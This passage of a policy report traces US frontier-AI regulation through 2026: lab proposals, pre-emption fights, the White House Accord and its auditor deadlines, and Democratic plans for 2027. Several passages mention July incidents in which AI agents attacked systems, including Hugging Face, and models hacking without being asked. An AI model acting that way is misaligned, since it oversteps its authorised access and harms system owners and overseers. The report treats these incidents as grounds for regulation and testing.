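The leading labs were often closer to the Democrats than to the White House on mandatory review. Anthropic welcomed Trump's order on June 2, in a statement quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. On June 10, its CEO, Dario Amodei, said the order should go further and require testing, and that the government should be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Commerce Department took Anthropic's newest models off the market on June 12.

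Amodei had not asked for that kind of power. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) suggests several ways to restrain the regulator. The agency might be allowed to act only on specific listed violations, such as a missing risk report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. It might have to go to court first, except in an emergency. It would also have to treat equally capable models alike, which Anthropic's defenders said Commerce had failed to do.

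OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed compulsory testing without a veto over release. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend fixes, and the developer would publish the findings along with its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. That would protect companies from a slow agency, but it would also let an administration weaken the law by underfunding CAISI.

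Google's position is less clear. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that labs would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of hacking, biological and "deception" abilities. The rules would become formal once the tests proved reliable.

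| | Testing | Power to stop a release | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compulsory, by the developer, with outside evaluators checking its risk assessments | Yes, with limits on the regulator | Keep them unless Congress passes a very strong law |
| OpenAI | Compulsory, by CAISI, once it has enough staff and expertise | No | Override those on frontier safety once a federal system is in place |
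| Google | Voluntary at first, by an industry-funded body (Hassabis's proposal) | Possibly later, through rules on access to the market | Lobbied in 2025 to block state AI rules |

Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Amodei wants an agency that can block releases "from Day 1". Anthropic's framework is more tentative and says governments could start with something lighter, then revisit the question as models improve.

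Meta does not appear to have published a comparable testing plan. In August 2025, it was lobbying alongside Google and OpenAI to stop states from regulating AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). Zuckerberg's reported role in the September 2026 accord also suggests he preferred agreements to laws.

Sceptics suspect the big labs of wanting rules that only they can afford to follow. The labs' own proposals would avoid the crudest form of this by exempting smaller developers. Anthropic's would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. OpenAI's head of global affairs says in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that startups and small developers should be exempt.

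But an exemption may not be enough for the smaller companies. Nolan found that developers of open-weight models were unsure whether they could submit their models to the voluntary framework, and some feared that customers would switch to closed models that seemed to have the government's approval. A bank, for example, might choose a tested model over an untested one even if the untested one is safe. Letting exempt developers volunteer for the same tests would help, if the testers had time.

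### Why pre-emption divides people who agree on testing

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered the Great American AI Act, the June draft that would override state laws for three years, the best federal plan for frontier safety so far. But in *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged that it would do more harm than good as written, because it would override so many state laws.

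Some Democrats were firmer, including Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs a House AI commission with Gottheimer. She denounced "any and all efforts" to override the states, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The foundation, which favours federal pre-emption, replies that the draft left many state laws in place, including general laws and laws on how people use AI.

Supporters of pre-emption want one set of rules for companies. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asks Congress to override certain state laws temporarily while it works out a lasting federal system. OpenAI's Lehane argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that states lack the classified systems and specialists needed for highly technical reviews. That is a good reason to have federal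 testers, but it doesn't explain why states should be barred from requiring safety reports.

Caleb Knapp of the Alliance for Secure AI thinks the patchwork of state laws is mostly hypothetical. California, New York and Illinois have been building on one another's laws, and in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, Knapp (2026) expects them to set a national standard in practice. He fears that the argument over pre-emption will block a testing law that many people in both parties support.

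People who want the same federal test can still disagree about whether it should replace state laws. Those who trust federal officials to test models well will see the state laws mainly as extra paperwork, while those who expect officials to be lax or to favour friendly companies will want the states as a backup. Democrats who had spent the summer accusing Trump of both laxity and favouritism had little reason to give up state laws in exchange for a promise that his administration would enforce a federal law.

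The timing of the change could also leave a gap in oversight. If Congress overrode the state laws on January 1 but CAISI needed 18 months to hire enough testers, developers would face neither the old rules nor the new tests during that time. Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points to this sort of risk in OpenAI's plan, which describes pre-emption in much more detail than the measurements and evaluators that testing would depend on. OpenAI does say that the federal framework should be in place first. Congress could enforce that order by delaying the override until the tests have begun.

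States can also react faster than Congress. In September, OpenAI endorsed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessors and one on AI auditors. Lehane wrote that the company had declined to support some of them before but changed its mind because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. A broad federal override might have prevented California from passing the bills on assessors and auditors.

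Warner's bill and S. 2938 avoid most of this dispute because they would leave nearly all state laws in place. For the same reason, companies that mainly want a single national standard have less reason to support either bill.

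## What had come of the Democrats' demands by December 2026?

While they were in the minority, the Democrats got little of what they had asked for. The voluntary framework was still secret in mid-October, and by the first week of December Congress had passed no law on testing frontier models. Trump had signed a safety agreement with six companies instead, but it has no legal force. The November elections gave Democrats control of Congress from January 2027.

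### The letter and the secret text

The five senators gave six officials 30 days to answer their August 3 letter, which made September 2 the deadline. It is unclear whether any of them replied. Agencies can answer lawmakers privately, and the senators had offered to accept a classified annex, so the administration could have met the deadline without the public knowing.

A private answer might have kept Congress informed, but it would have left part of the complaint unresolved because developers and customers still couldn't have read the rules that officials were applying. At least one of the five senators still wanted much more by late November. Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, quotes Mark Kelly asking for "safeguards and independent examiners in these companies, now".

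On September 9, a group of 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, which ARI (2026) released in full. The signatories, which disagree about much of AI policy, included the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen on the left, the free-market R Street Institute, and Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns for smaller government.

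The signatories accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts for security or confidentiality, but they wanted to see the standards, the requirements and how the review would operate. They were also concerned that if only the largest companies know how the review works, only those companies can prepare for it, and customers may move toward their models. Stan reported the same day that open-source developers had largely missed the White House's preview. This matters less if the review does exempt open-weight models, but the developers can't confirm that without the text.

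The organisations also argued that Congress needed the text because it was trying to write a law on the same subject. Josh Hawley unintentionally illustrated this a few days later. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes him as saying that the administration was doing some testing "informally" and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". The administration already had a written process, but without the text, a senator trying to improve on it could not have known what it contained.

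Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). A judge in such a case can read a document privately and order an agency to release all or part of it. Agencies can withhold properly classified material and can often withhold internal drafts, but they have a much weaker case for withholding a final policy they are applying. The White House announced in August that the framework was complete, which could hurt it in court, but it has also described the document as still evolving, which could help. These cases often take a year or more.

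The letter had no quick effect. CBS News reported the next day that the text was still unpublished, and it remained so in mid-October.

### Why no bill reached a vote in September

Pressure for a law grew in the second week of September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving models might lead to human extinction. Several other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also voiced their fears publicly. LaCasse cites a Punchbowl News report that OpenAI emailed congressional offices on September 9, urging them to "act now" on basic safety legislation.

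Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938, their year-old bill to have the Energy Department test advanced models. In a letter that Solender reported on September 15, they wrote that attacks by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage these agents could do. They added that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

The House was about to leave for a six-week recess lasting until after Election Day, and Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that it would not act on AI before then. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said of the companies, according to Roll Call. He also warned that a moratorium on AI development would cost the United States its lead over China. That is a reasonable objection to the pause Sanders and Casar wanted, but it does not apply to S. 2938, which would not stop anyone from developing a model.

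Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". That claim probably did not reassure the five senators, who had asked his officials six weeks earlier which laws they would use.

Senate Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating an AI safety bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Republican Ted Cruz of Texas. On September 10, Semafor's sources, whom LaCasse cites, thought it was the only such bill with a realistic chance before the election, and that the three senators might introduce it within days. By September 15 the senators hadn't released the text, and Thune wasn't sure it would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, didn't see any proposal that was ready for a vote.

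The negotiators also had to satisfy people who wanted different things. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the talks. She wanted strong federal standards with independent testing and opposed overriding state laws in exchange for weak federal standards. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who rejected Trump's "hoax" description, thought the industry should first work out how to regulate itself, and Congress could then put some of the results into law. So even Republicans who took the danger seriously might have voted against the tests Cantwell wanted.

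On September 16, 20 organisations and five individuals told the Senate what they considered the minimum for a federal law. They wanted:

- safety standards that the government sets and can enforce;
- compulsory audits by independent evaluators, including checks before companies use models internally;
- freedom for states to adopt stricter rules.

None of the four testing and shutdown bills introduced by then would meet all of these demands. Warner's bill and S. 2938 would require developers to give officials access, but neither sets a standard that a model must meet. The FRONTIER Act would override some state laws and let developers choose their own verifiers.

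The new letter, which ARI (2026) published, also shows how much easier it was to unite people against secrecy than in support of regulation. A week earlier, R Street and Americans for Prosperity had signed the request to publish the voluntary framework, but neither signed the new letter. Some conservatives did, including the Institute for Family Studies.

Hawley could press OpenAI harder than Casar could about the July attack on Hugging Face, because a committee run by the majority can usually issue a subpoena if it gets a poor answer. He sent the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions about the attack, with answers due on October 1, and told him that a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee planned to investigate. Casar had asked OpenAI more questions than that in August.

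California moved faster than Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that sets a date of January 1, 2028, for a state agency to designate independent organisations that will assess the risks of new frontier models. Another new law requires a register of AI auditors by the start of 2029.

### One senator's objection

At the end of September, Senate Democrats tried to pass a bill to create an AI Safety Board that would have had access to models for 45 days before release, compared with 21 days in Warner's bill and a maximum of 30 in Trump's order. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, and the attempt failed.

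One senator could stop the bill because its supporters had asked for unanimous consent, which skips the debate and the recorded vote. The request fails if any senator objects when the presiding officer asks.

The Senate passes many uncontroversial bills by unanimous consent, but the procedure is a poor test of support for a controversial one. Cruz's objection would have blocked the AI Safety Board bill even if the other 99 senators had wanted it. Democrats got only Cruz on record, because the other Republicans didn't have to say how they would have voted.

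A bill can still pass after an objection. Its supporters can ask again, persuade the majority leader to schedule it, or send it through a committee. Cruz had influence over the committee route too, since a committee's chair largely decides which bills it considers. Two weeks earlier, he had said that his committee was "working hard" on a possible session to amend and approve AI bills, though he wasn't sure the two parties could agree. A senator negotiating his own bill has little reason to let a rival one pass without changes, whatever he thinks of its contents.

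### The accord of September 29

Johnson had said in mid-September that he and Trump were "summoning" AI leaders to the White House. On September 29, the executives came to lunch and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI of any kind "Super Intelligence." The accord's name doesn't refer to the superintelligence that Sanders and Casar want to ban.

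The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which the White House later listed under SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members.

The companies agreed to have independent auditors assess whether their AI systems work as intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They also promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That promise addresses the July incidents more directly than Trump's order does, because it covers models that hack without being asked to, while the order is about measuring how well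 a model can hack.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it creates no legally binding obligations, so officials can't fine a company simply for failing to hire an auditor.

The promise might still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission has taken action against companies that broke public promises about privacy, on the grounds that this deceived customers. It could try the same with a company that advertised outside audits and never commissioned any. But the commission would have to choose to bring the case, and vague promises are hard to prove false. Embarrassment and fear of annoying Trump are probably stronger incentives to keep the promise. After the June 12 directive, companies had good reason for that fear, but it gives them no clearer idea of the rules than they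 had in August.

Attendees disagreed about how much the accord had settled. David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". The text mentions future "laws or regulations", so it allows for stronger measures. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but named no members.

The accord had no deadlines at first. A task force of officials took charge of it and adopted a charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. On December 3, it met with the six companies, and the White House published the dates that follow, which are taken from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

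| Date | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

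The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promises, but Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dates is tied to a model's release, so a company could hire its auditor on December 31 and launch a new model on January 1, before the auditor had looked at anything. The standards due in January are internal, so each of the six companies could end up with different ones.

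Democrats could count the auditors as a partial success, since the July incidents they had kept raising were part of the pressure on Trump to act. But the September 16 letter had asked for compulsory audits against government standards, and the accord lets companies choose whether to be audited.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes another part of the December 3 statement, in which the task force and the companies discussed AI companies' recent findings about cryptography and repeated the government's assessment that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The secret benchmark under Trump's order ought to measure skills like finding weaknesses in cryptography, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

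### The election and the Democrats' plans

The congressional elections took place on November 3. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) describes the Democrats as "the party retaking Congress next year", meaning both the House and the Senate. Republicans keep control until the new Congress meets in early January. Four days after the vote, Wilkins (2026) reported in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* that the incoming Democrats were already preparing a series of bills to regulate the AI industry.

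Some Democrats did not want to wait. On November 24, Axios reported that more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic had described growing fears that future models might not be safe to release. Brian Schatz of Hawaii responded that putting the issue off until next year was "absolutely indefensible", according to Mills. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland said Congress "must step up". Sanders again demanded an immediate pause in advanced AI development, going far beyond Kelly's request for examiners inside the companies.

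Waiting also means reintroducing the bills, because any bill that hasn't become law when a Congress ends expires. The FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act, Warner's bill and S. 2938 would all have to start again in January. Their sponsors can reintroduce the same text on the first day, but committees have to consider it afresh. The setback is limited, because none of the four had reached a floor vote.

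Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported on November 20 that Senate Democrats were debating how to establish guardrails quickly in the next Congress. A senator proposed a select committee, which a chamber creates for a particular subject, often temporarily.

House Democrats had been preparing a similar committee since before the election. Bill Foster of Illinois and Ted Lieu led the effort. LaCasse cites a Politico report that the committee would have subpoena power. Solender reports that Lieu had privately pitched it to Democratic leaders as a bipartisan body. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, was reportedly open to the idea. Foster said Congress must not repeat the Republicans' mistake of sitting "on the sidelines while AI rapidly shapes our future".

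The main obstacle to a select committee may be other Democrats, since members of committees that already deal with AI might not want to give up jurisdiction. The four testing and shutdown bills alone involve four departments, each with its own overseers in Congress. A select committee could look at all of this together, but select committees usually investigate rather than write laws, so a testing bill might still have to go through several existing committees.

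Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio has another plan in the House, to combine proposals on data centres' electricity costs, water use and secrecy into one bill, Broadband Breakfast reported on December 3. The bill wouldn't require model testing, but it would compete with testing bills for time and attention, and voters may find rising electricity costs easier to understand than compute thresholds.

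### What a majority can do while Trump can veto

Passing a bill would still be difficult. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and the Democratic caucus had 47 members before the election, so it would almost certainly still need Republican votes. A caucus of 51 in January, for example, would need nine Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone is present, so a caucus of 51 would need 16 Republican senators.

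Hawley, Obernolte and Moran have each backed an AI bill with a Democrat, so some Republicans are willing to regulate. But that doesn't mean 16 Republican senators would defy Trump on the same bill. He might not veto every testing bill, though. The accord he signed mentions future laws, OpenAI has been lobbying for mandatory national rules, and 73% of respondents to a September Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

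A testing bill would have a better chance as part of a law that Trump needs. Congress passes a defence policy bill almost every year, and Warner's plan would fit into it because the NSA belongs to the War Department. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him, the only time it did so in his first term. Congress could also use a spending bill to bar agencies from spending money on the voluntary review unless they publish its criteria. Trump could veto that too, but he would be risking a government shutdown to keep the criteria secret. Both routes need Republican votes in the Senate.

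Investigations don't need Trump's signature or, in most cases, Republican votes. From January, Democratic chairs can call the hearing that Casar and Ramirez requested in August. The Republican-led Senate had already questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang at a contentious hearing in early December, where he acknowledged that smugglers had taken his company's chips to China, the Associated Press reported. But Casar and Ramirez had wanted the heads of the largest AI companies to answer for the July incidents.

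A committee could also subpoena the voluntary framework. The White House might refuse, claiming a right to keep presidential advice confidential. Any prosecution for defying the subpoena would have to come from the Justice Department, which answers to Trump. Lawsuits over such refusals are slow. House Democrats subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021, after Trump had left office.

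The companies may be a quicker source. They can't claim executive privilege over their own records, and OpenAI would find a subpoena for its logs much harder to refuse than Casar's letter. Officials reportedly stopped companies from copying the finished framework in August, but several companies had reportedly commented on an earlier draft and may still have it, along with the changes they requested. Those documents would overlap with the records Warren and Blumenthal requested from the administration in October, and would show which parts of the review the industry had tried to change.

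The accord also gives committee chairs something specific to ask about soon after they take over. By January 31, each of the six companies should have an auditor and a set of minimum standards, and each aims to have had a board committee review its compliance. A chair could ask to see the standards and question the auditor in public, though the accord does not require any company to allow either.
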